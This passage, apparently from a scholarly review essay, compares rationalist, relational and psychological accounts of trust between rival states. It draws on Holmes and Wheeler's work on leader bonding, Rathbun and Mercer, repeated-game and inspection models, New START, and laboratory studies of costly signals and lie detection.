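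Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argued that the human brain has dedicated machinery for working out what others intend from cues they give in person, and that this gives leaders more certainty about each other than game-theoretic models allow. He proposed that it works through the mirror neuron system. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and the idea is that an observer grasps an intention by partly simulating it. Neuroscientists dispute how much these cells explain, and experiments on whether people can spot insincerity address a separate question.

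Holmes (2018), in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, applied the argument to cases from Munich in 1938 to the end of the Cold War. He argues that a meeting may reassure two leaders that neither wants to attack, or may let one detect the other's aggressive plans. He also thinks that people read specific intentions more accurately than vague ones, so it should be easier to tell whether a leader means to withdraw from a particular territory next year than whether he is well disposed in general.

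Munich is an awkward case for anyone who relies on personal impressions, because Neville Chamberlain trusted Adolf Hitler too much after meeting him. Van de Wetering criticizes Wheeler for mentioning the episode only as something historians debate, and argues that Wheeler's theory needs to explain when such errors happen.

Holmes's and Wheeler's claims are compatible but distinct. Holmes's claim is about gaining information by reading a person correctly, which someone can do without feeling any bond. Wheeler adds that what leaders learn when they meet can change what they want.

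### Four conditions for a bond

*Trusting Enemies* explained what a bond does once it exists, but not why some leaders form one and others don't. To answer that, Holmes and Wheeler turned to the American sociologist Randall Collins, who studies small encounters such as conversations, ceremonies and chance meetings. Collins calls these interaction rituals, and he thinks they succeed under four conditions. Holmes and Wheeler interpreted each condition to fit rival leaders.

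| Condition | Collins's general meaning | Between rival leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily co-presence | People are close enough to affect one another physically | The leaders meet in person |
| Barriers to outsiders | Everybody knows who is taking part and who is not | The leaders shut out others, by leaving them behind or by ignoring them |
| Mutual focus of attention | People attend to the same thing and know that they do | Both accept that fear on both sides drives the conflict, and each knows the other accepts it |
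| Shared mood | People feel the same emotion | Each identifies with the other's interests and sees the other as a human being |

The barrier between leaders and outsiders can be social rather than physical. Interpreters and note-takers sat in the room with Reagan and Gorbachev, but the two men could still treat the conversation as their own. In 2018 Kim Jong-un and the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, went further and spent half an hour alone on a bench at Panmunjom, on the border between the two Koreas.

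The diplomatic version depends mainly on a shared focus of attention. If one leader understands that both sides are trapped in a security dilemma and the other doesn't, they have no common focus, and the meeting will probably fail. Even when both understand it, each has to find out that the other does. Holmes and Wheeler think this discovery has to come before a shared mood can develop between enemies. Collins gives attention and mood more equal weight and thinks each strengthens the other.

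When all four conditions hold, people fall into rhythm and feel an excitement that Émile Durkheim, writing about religious ceremonies, called collective effervescence. They come away with what Collins calls emotional energy, meaning confidence, enthusiasm and a readiness to take the initiative. They also feel solidarity, a sense of belonging together, which according to Collins brings trust. The feeling from a single encounter fades, but a chain of successful encounters can make it last, which is one reason to expect more from a series of summits than from one.

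Holmes and Wheeler's most detailed evidence comes from speed dating. Daniel McFarland, Dan Jurafsky and Craig Rawlings analyzed about 1,100 four-minute dates to find what was associated with a sense of connection. Traits such as height explained a good deal, but how the couple talked also mattered. The dates went best when both people kept the conversation on the woman, who talked about herself while the man showed sympathy and appreciation.

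This is fair evidence that chemistry depends on more than the traits people bring with them, but speed dating is very different from a summit. Speed daters are strangers looking for a connection, while leaders arrive with a history and instructions. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a woman who already likes her date may talk about herself more freely.

The diplomatic version has a deeper problem with cause and effect. In *Trusting Enemies*, bonding consists of identifying with the other's interests and seeing the other as human. In the later model, the same two things make up the shared mood that is supposed to produce the bond. If bonding means the same thing in both, the prediction that leaders will bond when all four conditions hold is partly true by definition.

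Holmes and Wheeler partly acknowledge this difficulty, asking whether Kim and Moon's half hour on the bench helped create a bond or showed that one already existed. They also point out that leaders may meet only when an agreement is already in reach, which would make summits look more effective than they are. They recommend close study of transcripts, and mention wearable sensors that record speech patterns to measure rapport without asking the leaders whether a bond formed.

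### Meetings that go flat or go wrong

Collins thinks that many encounters produce only boredom and a wish to leave. In others, one side takes control of the conversation and leaves the other feeling humiliated, which sociologists call a domination ritual. Bramsen (2023), in *The Micro-sociology of International Meetings*, studies both kinds of meeting, as well as those that bring the parties closer.

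The standard example of domination is the Vienna summit of June 1961 between John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy said afterward that Khrushchev "just beat the hell out of me." Holmes and Wheeler think there is strong evidence that Khrushchev's low opinion of Kennedy after Vienna contributed to his decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba the following year.

Kennedy also said that the two of them at least knew better where they stood. So the meeting conveyed information, but it may still have made war more likely. Summits are not necessarily a safe first step, because a meeting can reveal inexperience as easily as goodwill, and a leader's inexperience may encourage a rival who was hesitating.

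The model can be used to identify which conditions are missing in a bad meeting, usually the common focus or the shared mood, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether the meeting will be dull or end in rage. Holmes and Wheeler describe two kinds of misplaced empathy common in bad meetings. A leader may project, assuming that the other side thinks as he would in its place. Or he may understand the other side's fears well without either leader knowing that the understanding is mutual.

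Some leaders will find bonding harder than others. People with narcissistic personality disorder can often work out what someone else is thinking but struggle to feel what that person feels, which a shared mood requires.

Leaders sometimes understand each other but have opposed interests. After meeting Barack Obama in September 2013, Vladimir Putin said that they heard and understood each other's arguments but did not agree. Holmes and Wheeler concede that leaders with completely incompatible goals may be unable to bond at all. A leader bent on expansion may understand the security dilemma well and exploit the other side's empathy. In Kydd's terms, the relational view works best when both states are benign, which is also when costly signals work best.

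### Nuclear crises and contact at a distance

Holmes and Wheeler (2026), in *Interpersonal Diplomacy*, apply the model to leaders in confrontations involving nuclear weapons. They first ask why some leaders seek out their adversaries while others avoid them. Their case studies cover Kennedy and Khrushchev from 1961 to 1963, Rajiv Gandhi of India and Zia-ul-Haq of Pakistan from 1984 to 1988, and Benazir Bhutto's dealings with Gandhi and his successor V. P. Singh from 1988 to 1990. Holmes and Wheeler argue that relations between leaders can decisively change the course of a crisis, and they include cases in which trust was thwarted.

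The Kennedy case challenges Holmes and Wheeler's earlier model. They now describe Kennedy and Khrushchev as moving from distrust to trust, but the two never met again after Vienna. If they came to trust each other, they did it mostly by letter. In 2019 Holmes and Wheeler had largely followed Collins, who doubts that people can build much solidarity without being in the same place. They also had their own doubts about video calls, which show the head but not the body and can't guarantee that nobody is listening off camera. But they left open whether the letters exchanged during the missile crisis had undone some of the damage from Vienna. In their 2026 book they ask directly whether physical presence is required, and explore how letters and virtual technology might reproduce parts of a meeting.

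If letters can build trust between leaders, the theory becomes more useful, since most rivals in a crisis can write to each other and few can meet. But it also becomes less distinctive. Letters don't convey tone of voice or posture, so the bodily mechanism that Holmes proposed in 2013 can't explain trust that grows through them. Kennedy and Khrushchev could also judge each other by their actions between 1961 and 1963. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and both governments signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A rationalist would say that the two leaders were reassured by these acts rather than by the letters.

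The South Asian cases raise a different problem, because one of the leaders died. Gandhi and Zia agreed verbally in December 1985 that neither country would attack the other's nuclear facilities. Zia died in a plane crash in August 1988, and India and Pakistan signed the agreement that December, when Gandhi visited Bhutto in Islamabad. The agreement is still in force, so the commitment did not depend on both Gandhi and Zia remaining in power, whatever they felt about each other.

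### Obama and Khamenei

Wheeler also examines Barack Obama and Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who never met. Obama took office in January 2009 offering to extend a hand to governments that would unclench their fists. In March he sent a video message for Nowruz, the Persian new year, in which he addressed Iran's leaders as well as its people and called the country by its official name, the Islamic Republic of Iran. Khamenei, the supreme leader, who had the final say on Iran's nuclear program, replied the next day in a speech in Mashhad. He said that he had heard new words but seen no new conduct, pointed to the sanctions, and questioned whether the outstretched hand was an iron one in a velvet glove. He also promised that Iran would change if the United States did.

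Relations then got worse. In September Obama and his allies revealed that Iran had been building a second uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. In October negotiators in Geneva discussed a plan for Iran to send most of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for research reactor fuel, but Iran backed away from the terms. By June 2010 the United Nations Security Council had imposed new sanctions.

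In the relational account, this failure arose because neither leader had an index of the other's sincerity. Obama's message showed some awareness that Iran might be acting out of fear, but Khamenei had no way of knowing whether that awareness was real. Each side therefore assumed the worst about the other's moves. American officials saw a secret plant as proof of a weapons program, and Khamenei saw continuing sanctions as proof that nothing had changed. Holmes and Wheeler give a related example of projection, in which Western strategists conclude that Iran must want a bomb because they would want one if they were surrounded by Iran's enemies.

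The rationalist account does not depend on any of this. An American president risks little by sending a friendly video, and one who wanted to overthrow the Iranian government might well have sent the same message to keep his allies' support. Obama had renewed existing sanctions a week earlier. When Khamenei demanded changed conduct, he was in effect asking for a costly signal.

Both accounts fit this case, and we can't use it to tell which is right, because Khamenei received neither a costly concession nor a visit. A visit was nearly impossible. Khamenei had not left Iran since becoming supreme leader in 1989, and after the disputed election of June 2009 he was dealing with mass protests at home. The lack of a meeting may have been more a result of the bad relationship than a cause of it.

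In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States and other powers that limited its nuclear program. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, recalled that he and the Iranian foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, ended every meeting laughing and convinced that they would come back. Wheeler, whom van de Wetering quotes, calls interpersonal trust an enabling condition of the deal but not a sufficient one. That seems about right. The negotiators' relationship probably kept the talks going, but the agreement relied on unusually intrusive inspections and did not require a bond between the top leaders, Obama and Khamenei, who had not met.

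### How much of bonding is updating

A rationalist can accept nearly everything Wheeler reports about summits and still deny that a bond between leaders explains their outcomes. In this view, a meeting is another source of evidence about the other leader, and what looks like bonding is a leader revising an estimate of how trustworthy the other is.

The arithmetic is easy to supply. Suppose that a sincere leader makes a good impression 80% of the time and an insincere one 40% of the time. A leader whose trust starts at 1/3 and who gets a good impression should raise it to 1/2. A second good meeting takes it to 67%, a third to 80% and a fourth to 89%, which is what the stag hunt payoffs required when betrayal would cost 4. Over four summits a suspicious leader would turn into a trusting one, and might describe it afterward as friendship. (The figures assume that each impression is independent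 evidence. A gifted liar would fool the same person every time, so the real gain from later meetings would be smaller.)

Keren Yarhi-Milo, the other reviewer in the Jervis and colleagues exchange, identified a similar weakness. She asked whether the index of trustworthiness comes before bonding or results from it. Wheeler had written that leaders need bonded trust before they can interpret signals accurately, yet the index looks like an accurately interpreted signal. Wheeler replied that by signals he meant acts of state such as Sadat's journey, and that the index, which comes from cues exchanged in person, comes before bonding.

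The reply makes his account consistent, but it also moves it much closer to the rationalist one. If the process has to start with evidence about the other leader's trustworthiness, its first stage is updating. Kydd's model leaves out this kind of evidence, but a rationalist could add it without changing the model in any basic way.

Updating on a fixed type still can't reproduce two things. The first is a change in what the leader wants. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each side, that exploiting a cooperative rival is worth 1.5, and that the victim loses 1. A leader with these preferences is hostile in the sense used earlier. Now suppose he comes to care about the other country and counts its gains and losses at a fraction *w* of his own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1 + *w* to him, and exploitation is worth 1.5 − *w*. Once *w* passes 0.25, he prefers cooperation, so his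 type has changed from hostile to benign even though he has learned nothing new about his rival. Constructivists had raised this possibility.

This is still game theory, so a rationalist can describe a bond. But the claim that leaders form a bond is different from the claim that meetings reveal intentions, and it needs different evidence. That evidence would be a case in which a leader gave something up for the other side's benefit when he had no doubt about its intentions and nothing to gain by reassuring it.

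The other is suspension, for which the evidence is thin. Geoffrey Hosking, a historian who reviewed *Trusting Enemies* in 2019, accepted much of it but questioned how identity and suspension had worked in the cases Wheeler describes. He also pointed to the background work of other officials, which leaders tend to leave out when they describe their own friendships. If advisers had already settled the main points, the leaders' warmth at the summit might have resulted from the agreement.

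Wheeler names two signs of a bond between leaders, talk of the bond and an absence of risk calculation. Trump said of Kim Jong-un, "I do trust him," and South Korean officials reported that Kim felt the same way. Stein took this as a bond that had failed to produce an agreement. The second Trump–Kim summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, had ended in failure, and North Korea was testing short-range missiles again by May. Wheeler thought it too early to say that a bond existed. He and Holmes had already suggested that one or both men might be faking it to lull the other into concessions. The leaders' statements can't rule this out, because someone faking trust would say the same things.

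The absence of calculation is harder to observe. The American and North Korean militaries went on planning for war, but Wheeler regards this as compatible with suspension, because a government can hedge while its leader does not. Keating and Ruzicka's hedging test therefore does not work here. Researchers have to rely on evidence of the leaders' private thinking in letters, diaries and notes of conversations, which governments usually release decades later, if at all.

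## Trust as a disposition, and cooperation without trust

In Wheeler's account, leaders come to trust a particular enemy by meeting him. Some people expect good faith even from those they have never met, and the political scientist Brian Rathbun thinks this disposition has shaped international institutions. Other scholars doubt that rivals need trust at all, because the prospect of retaliation and good inspections can deter both sides from cheating.

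### Generalized trust

Psychologists use the term generalized trust for a standing expectation that other people are mostly trustworthy. The political scientist Eric Uslaner distinguishes it from two other kinds by how each is stated. Strategic trust follows Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X," and rests on information about B's interests in the matter. Particularized trust is "A trusts B," where B is usually someone who shares A's identity. Generalized trust is just "A trusts." Because generalized trust is a trait of A, two officials with the same information about a rival can trust that rival to different degrees.

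Rathbun's *Before Hegemony* (2011) drew on decades of laboratory games in which experimenters first asked people how they expected others to play. Those who expected cooperation cooperated more, even though they knew nothing about their partners, and they tolerated some early defection. But they stopped cooperating with partners who kept defecting, and they were better than others at judging what type of player they had faced. People who expected the worst defected even in games like the stag hunt.

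A rationalist could treat generalized trust as the starting value of *t* in Kydd's model, which does not explain where that value comes from. Suppose two senators each want to be at least 50% sure a rival is trustworthy before cooperating, and one starts at 70% and the other at 20%. The rival then makes a friendly gesture that trustworthy states would always make and hostile states would make half the time. The first senator should move to 82% and the second to 33%, so they still disagree about whether to cooperate, and neither has made a mistake.

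But a starting value cannot explain why trusting people also cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas, where trust should make no difference. Many of them probably value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which would turn the experimenter's prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### Wilson, Lodge and the League of Nations

Rathbun's main historical comparison is the American fight over the League of Nations in 1919 and 1920. Woodrow Wilson and his Republican opponents governed the same country, with the same power and geography, so differences in circumstances cannot explain their disagreement.

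The League's covenant, which followed Wilson's vision closely, required members to submit disputes to settlement before using force or face automatic economic sanctions. Members could not vote on their own cases, and they promised to help any member that came under attack. A rationalist would expect a government making such demanding promises to protect itself by keeping the membership small or by creating an authority strong enough to punish violators. Wilson wanted a universal League and no such authority. He thought a moral obligation was more binding than a legal one, and once told his daughter that "most people are fundamentally good."

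Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Senate's Republicans and chaired its foreign relations committee, wanted to deal with "human nature as it is and not as it ought to be." He accepted that the United States had interests abroad, but feared that other nations would draw it into their wars. Lodge complained that the League had no real force behind its promises, yet neither he nor his allies proposed giving it any. Rathbun thinks generalized distrust explains this apparent contradiction, because people who expect others to cheat see the most need for a strong authority but are the least willing to submit to one.

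Lodge offered to ratify the treaty with reservations that would have allowed the United States to withdraw, disclaimed any advance commitment to defend other members, and kept American domestic affairs and the Monroe Doctrine (the American claim to keep European powers out of the Western Hemisphere) outside the League's authority. Wilson refused to compromise. The Senate rejected the treaty both with and without the reservations, and the United States never joined the League.

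Rathbun also compared how often each senator sided with Wilson, over 90 votes, with a score for how liberal or conservative the senator's voting record was. Psychologists have linked conservative views to a stronger sense of threat, so he used the score as a stand-in for trust. The correlation was very high overall, at 0.83, but it was 0.42 among Democrats and 0.18 among Republicans. The Republican figure rose to 0.49 when he left out seven isolationists.

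The drop suggests that party loyalty accounts for a good part of the 0.83, although correlations also shrink when the people compared are more alike. The scores probably also reflect the League votes themselves, since they draw on a senator's whole voting record. The private letters and closed meetings are better evidence. Wilson doubted in private, as he did in public, that members would often break their promises, and Lodge had held his gloomy view of human nature long before he led his party.

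Survey researchers can now ask people about trust directly. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans who trust other people are more likely to view NATO, the European Union and the United Nations favorably, and to want their country to be active in world affairs. This is the pattern Rathbun's argument predicts, though the survey covered the public rather than leaders.

### The veto in the United Nations

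Franklin Roosevelt wanted the great powers to police the peace after the Second World War. The officials who planned the United Nations for him, chiefly Secretary of State Cordell Hull and his aide Leo Pasvolsky, admired Woodrow Wilson. An early draft obliged a council to act against any state that broke the peace and required only three of the four great powers to agree, so the council could have ordered action over American objections.

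The planners then added a great-power veto and dropped the automatic guarantee, largely because they needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Arthur Vandenberg, the most influential Republican on the subject, doubted that promises of joint force would be worth much in a crisis and wanted to preserve American sovereignty. The Senate approved the charter with only two votes against.

Vandenberg's position also helps to distinguish general distrust from distrust of a particular rival. By the end of the negotiations, the Republicans were the most suspicious of the Soviet Union, which was insisting on a broad veto for itself. Someone worried mainly about Moscow should have wanted to limit the veto. Vandenberg would not accept any significant limit, and he noted the irony that a broader veto would make it harder for the organization to involve America against its will. A rationalist could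 reply that he may have judged entrapment to be the larger risk, but this does not explain why Democrats with the same information judged otherwise.

Rathbun's 2012 book, *Trust in International Cooperation*, extends the argument to NATO and concludes that trust comes before international organizations and makes them possible. The Second World War had damaged that trust, and American officials almost stopped talking about the goodness of mankind. Rathbun thinks the disposition to trust survived, because Hull's planners still wanted a larger and more binding organization than Roosevelt did.

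### Trust as an emotional belief

Jonathan Mercer agrees with Rathbun that trust goes beyond information, but he thinks it comes from feeling. His *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics* (2005) defines an emotional belief as a generalization about someone's lasting character that involves "certainty beyond evidence," and says trust is one. If A expects B to cooperate only because cheating would hurt B, that incentive explains A's confidence and the word "trust" adds nothing. The incentive may also keep trust from growing, because A will attribute B's good behavior to the situation rather than to B.

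This objection is strongest against accounts that rest on incentives. Part of it doesn't apply to Kydd's model, because his benign state would rather cooperate than cheat even in a single encounter with no punishment to follow. But Kydd's governments are only as confident as their evidence allows, and Mercer thinks people whose confidence goes no further than the evidence do not trust.

Mercer answers the charge that this makes trust irrational by citing the work of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. One of Damasio's patients lost the ability to feel emotion after surgery for a brain tumor. He kept his memory, language and intelligence but made one bad decision after another. Another patient spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for an appointment. These cases are good evidence that people need feelings to choose sensibly, but much weaker evidence that feeling leads one government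 to trust another.

Mercer argues that the feeling of trust comes from group identity. The psychologist Henri Tajfel found that people favor their own group even when an experimenter has invented the groups, and later research found that members rate one another as more honest and loyal than outsiders. This kind of trust can join millions of people who have never met, whereas Wheeler's bond joins two leaders who have met. Group-based trust is also harder to extend to an enemy, because the identity that makes members trust one another marks the rival as an outsider.

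The difference from the rationalist view matters most when a partner does something that looks hostile. Suppose that two governments are each 90% sure that a partner is benign, and the partner then does something that hostile states always do. A detached government thinks benign states do it 40% of the time, so its trust falls to 78%. A government that is fond of its partner gives it the benefit of the doubt and thinks benign states do it 90% of the time, so its trust falls only to 89%. This is useful if the partner is benign, because the relationship survives a misunderstanding, but dangerous if the partner is hostile.

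Mercer (2010), in *Emotional Beliefs*, applies the argument to beliefs about credibility, saying that emotion is part of them and strengthens them. Balzacq (2022), in *Renewing the Study of Trust in World Politics*, treats feeling and calculation as two dimensions of any trusting relationship. This description is probably right, but it doesn't settle which one prevails when they conflict.

### Repeated dealings, punishment and inspection

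Kydd's hostile state always cheats in the last round, but it may never cheat if there is no last round. Robert Axelrod explored this possibility in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), using tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against each other. Tit for tat, a simple program that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, won the first tournament and a larger second one.

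The payoffs in Kydd's model show why cooperation without trust can work. A hostile state gets 2/3 from mutual cooperation, 1 from cheating a cooperator and 1/3 from mutual defection. Suppose its rival cooperates until cheated and then defects for good. By cheating, the hostile state gains 1/3 now and loses 1/3 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, those later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) times 1/3 today. When δ is at least 1/2, they equal or exceed the gain from cheating, so two governments that are certain of each other's hostility can cooperate indefinitely.

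Retaliation requires somebody to notice the cheating, which is where inspection comes in. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* in each round, and the rival learns of it in no other way, cooperation holds when

*q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

Inspectors need to catch a cheat only one time in four when δ is 0.8, but two times in three when δ is 0.6. An imperfect inspection system can therefore be enough for governments that care about the future, but it may fail for a government that expects to lose power or go to war soon.

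Cooperation is also harder to sustain when betrayal brings a larger gain. If one successful betrayal is worth 3 instead of 1, δ has to be at least 0.875 even when inspectors catch everything. A betrayal that leaves the victim unable to retaliate, as a disarming nuclear strike might, cannot be punished in a later round. Cooperation without trust is therefore hardest to sustain where a betrayal would do the most damage.

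Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, used similar reasoning to build a theory of international institutions that would explain how the US-sponsored order could outlast American dominance. In his theory, states create institutions because they don't trust each other. Institutions can lengthen the time over which states expect to deal with each other, link issues so that a state that cheats on one loses out on others, and monitor compliance.

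Rathbun objects that governments have to trust each other somewhat before they can set up the monitor. He adds that mutual defense is not really a repeated exchange, because attacks are rare and almost never fall on two members at once, so a state may wait decades to find out whether its allies will keep their word. This is a fair point about the League, but it applies less to arms control, where each side can check the other's conduct every year. The United Nations also partly supports Keohane, since distrustful senators agreed to join once a veto protected them.

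Russell Hardin's view falls between these camps. He counts confidence that a partner wants to keep the relationship going as trust, and calls it encapsulated interest. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that trust of this kind is just knowledge or power, but Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, considers that objection a serious oversimplification. Whether or not it counts as trust, this kind of cooperation should end when the relationship is no longer worth keeping. In *Cooperation Without Trust?*, Cook, Hardin and Levi argue that a great deal of cooperation doesn't need even this kind of trust, because the parties design commitments that make keeping a promise worthwhile.

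### New START and the hedging test

Cooperation that rests on trust can look the same from the outside as cooperation that rests on punishment. Keating and Ruzicka would tell them apart by whether a state still hedges. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, used hedging to measure trust between Europe's microstates and their partners over several centuries. Most of these tiny countries were careful and accepted only arrangements with opt-out clauses, a large say in joint decisions, and expiry dates.

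New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had hedges of all three kinds. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice, a joint commission dealt with disputes, and the treaty ran for ten years with a possible extension of up to five. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried. Both countries also watched each other by satellite. The United States kept a reserve of stored warheads, which its planners called "the hedge," that it could load back onto its missiles and bombers.

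This was not a trusting relationship by Keating and Ruzicka's test, but the governments cooperated for about a decade. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. The interest-based account explains Russia's promise fairly easily, since openly exceeding the limits would have invited the Americans to load their reserve warheads.

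The test is less reliable for measuring change. An earlier treaty, START I, had let American monitors watch the gates of a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock, and New START dropped the arrangement. Russia had resented the monitoring as one-sided and wanted it gone, so the loss of this hedge does not necessarily mean that trust had grown. The stored warheads are ambiguous too, because American planners also kept them in case a weapon design turned out to be faulty.

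| Position | What trust is | What creates it | Who holds it | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalist | The probability that a rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it | Costly signals | A government weighing evidence | Acts that hostile states are more likely to take |
| Relational | A bond that goes beyond calculation | Personal contact between leaders | The leaders themselves | Betrayal, or a meeting that humiliates one side |
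| Psychological | A general expectation of good faith (Rathbun) or an emotional belief (Mercer) | An outlook on human nature, or a shared identity | Individuals, parties and groups | Persistent bad faith, though slowly, or loss of the shared identity |
| Cooperation without trust | Unnecessary, or for Hardin a judgment about the other's interests | Repeated dealings, punishment and inspection make cooperation pay | Nobody needs to | Cooperation fails when cheating goes unseen, the prize is too large or the future stops mattering |

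## Do rivals learn more from costly acts or from meeting?

In his introduction to the debate about Wheeler's book (Jervis and colleagues), Robert Jervis remarked that every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations with the other side, and that most academic theories ignore these relations. Meetings could change negotiators' minds without making their beliefs more accurate, so a comparison with costly acts has to cover both how much each changes beliefs and how much each improves their accuracy. Laboratory studies are good at measuring accuracy because the experimenter knows who is lying. Historical studies mostly show what leaders paid attention to.

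### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes designed an easy test of Kydd's model, in which people knew the rules, the payoffs and the odds. A theory that fails under those conditions is unlikely to do better in a real crisis. They ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations.

In each game a computer paired two subjects at random and secretly made each benign or hostile. It told both the chance that the other was benign (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) and the stakes of the first round (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2). Between the two rounds, each subject guessed the other's type for a 50-cent reward and stated how sure they were. The subjects could not talk to each other.

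The results followed the pattern Kydd's model predicts. As the stakes rose, early cooperation fell faster among hostile subjects than among benign ones. Benign subjects made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at stakes of 0.2 and nearly 85% at stakes of 2. Subjects noticed this and raised their trust more after a costlier gesture. Pairs of benign subjects cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

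Benign pairs cooperated far less than the model predicted. They should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all trust levels pooled, real pairs did so just over 40% of the time at the best stake, 0.6. With trust at 2/3, the best rate was 54%. With trust at 1/3, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at stakes between 0.4 and 1, a range that includes part of the window in which they should have been able to identify each other.

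Subjects lost money by being cautious. With trust at 2/3 and stakes of 0.6, a benign subject could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in the first round and 65 cents by defecting. Yet benign subjects defected 43.4% of the time in the conditions where early cooperation was the better choice.

The defectors were also worse at judging others. When they saw the other side cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for cooperators. They guessed the other's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for cooperators. The computer had told both players in a pair the same odds, so the gap probably reflects how people interpret cooperation rather than what they knew beforehand, though the two groups may have faced somewhat different mixes of stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait that only some people have. That fits Rathbun's account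 of distrustful senators better than it fits a theory in which anarchy makes every government assume the worst.

The subjects were undergraduates, and Yoder and Haynes think experienced officials might behave more as the model predicts, which would shrink the shortfall. But the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments tested on both elites and ordinary people, and reported in 2022 that political scientists overstate the differences between the two groups. The bigger difference between the laboratory and diplomacy is that the subjects knew the stakes and the odds exactly, which no government does.

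### One gesture, several readings

People may disagree even about how costly a gesture is to its sender. Drawing on survey experiments on reassurance, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) argue in *The Price of Peace* that people tend to accept signals that fit their general outlook and look for reasons to dismiss those that don't. A dove may therefore see a concession as costly while a hawk sees it as a maneuver. If so, a state will have the most trouble reassuring the hawks on the other side, whom it most needs to reassure.

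However, rational people with different starting beliefs can keep disagreeing about a signal, like the two senators imagined earlier, so disagreement alone doesn't prove bias. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), says that bias shows when two people start from the same belief, see the same evidence, and change their beliefs by different amounts. Some may not change their beliefs at all, or may change them in response to something that cost the sender nothing.

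In one of the best tests on real politicians, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) gave members of the Israeli Knesset a scenario with signals that either sank costs or tied a government's hands. Both kinds of signal made the members think the sender was more resolved, as the theory predicts. But how credible the members found the signals depended on their foreign policy dispositions, not on their military or political experience. The signals were about willingness to fight, which Yoder thinks is easier to convey than goodwill.

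People may also find hostile acts more credible as signals than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took a foreign state's mobilization of a small part of its army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

The article calls this a negativity bias, and it may well be one, but Kydd's model would also produce some asymmetry. A hostile state has more reason to make friendly gestures than a benign state has to make threatening ones, so a sensible observer should often learn more from a threat than from a friendly gesture. The model can't easily explain indifference to a large withdrawal, though, since a state planning an attack would not want to send most of its army home.

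Governments also interpret signals in groups. *Diplomacy by Committee*, a large experiment led by Carly Wayne and published in October 2025, compared groups with individuals. Groups initially thought the adversary more resolved than individuals did, and they revised that view less when given new information. This experiment also tested perceptions of resolve, but if groups are equally slow to revise their view of a rival's motives, the laboratory test of Kydd's model, in which each subject decided alone, overstates the effect of costly signals.

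Recent work also challenges the relational side. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, used matching surveys in China and the United States. Respondents showed the reasoning that drives the security dilemma, the Chinese more strongly than the Americans. Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, often leading them to choose escalation. Perhaps someone who sees that the rival is frightened also expects the rival to arm. The result casts doubt on the hope that empathy alone will calm a rivalry, though Wheeler treats security dilemma sensibility as only a first step.

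### Spotting a liar

Meetings would be a good source of information if people could tell an honest counterpart from a dishonest one. Psychologists usually test this ability by asking some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth while judges watch, listen or read. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. People whose jobs involve detecting lies, such as police officers, did no better than students.

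These rates can go into Bayes' rule alongside those from Yoder and Haynes's experiment. Truthful speakers seemed honest 61% of the time and liars 53% of the time, so a truthful speaker is about 1.15 times as likely as a liar to seem honest. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, about half the players across the three trust levels were benign, so benign players cooperated at most 1.5 times as often as hostile ones at the lowest stakes and about 5.5 times as often at the highest. The last column shows how each piece of evidence should change an observer's trust if it starts at 1/3.

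| Evidence | How much likelier from the trustworthy kind | Trust afterward |
|---|---|---|
| The other side seems honest (Bond and DePaulo) | 1.15 times | 37% |
| The other side cooperates at stakes of 0.2 (Yoder and Haynes) | up to 1.5 times | up to 43% |
| The other side cooperates at stakes of 2 (Yoder and Haynes) | about 5.5 times | about 73% |

The comparison is rough because the two literatures use very different tasks, but the gap between the first and last rows is large. Even an act that requires little sacrifice compares well with a face-to-face impression as evidence. If a sincere leader makes a good impression twice as often as an insincere one, as assumed earlier, four summits could raise trust from 33% to 89%. At the rate Bond and DePaulo found, the same increase would take about twenty summits.

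Some of their other results also bear on summits. People were better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see, which does not suggest that posture and expression carry most of the information. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked more deceptive, so a sincere leader with a lot at stake in the meeting might make a poor impression. People also tended to think the person they were interacting with was honest, so a leader who comes home impressed may be reporting what most people feel after most conversations.

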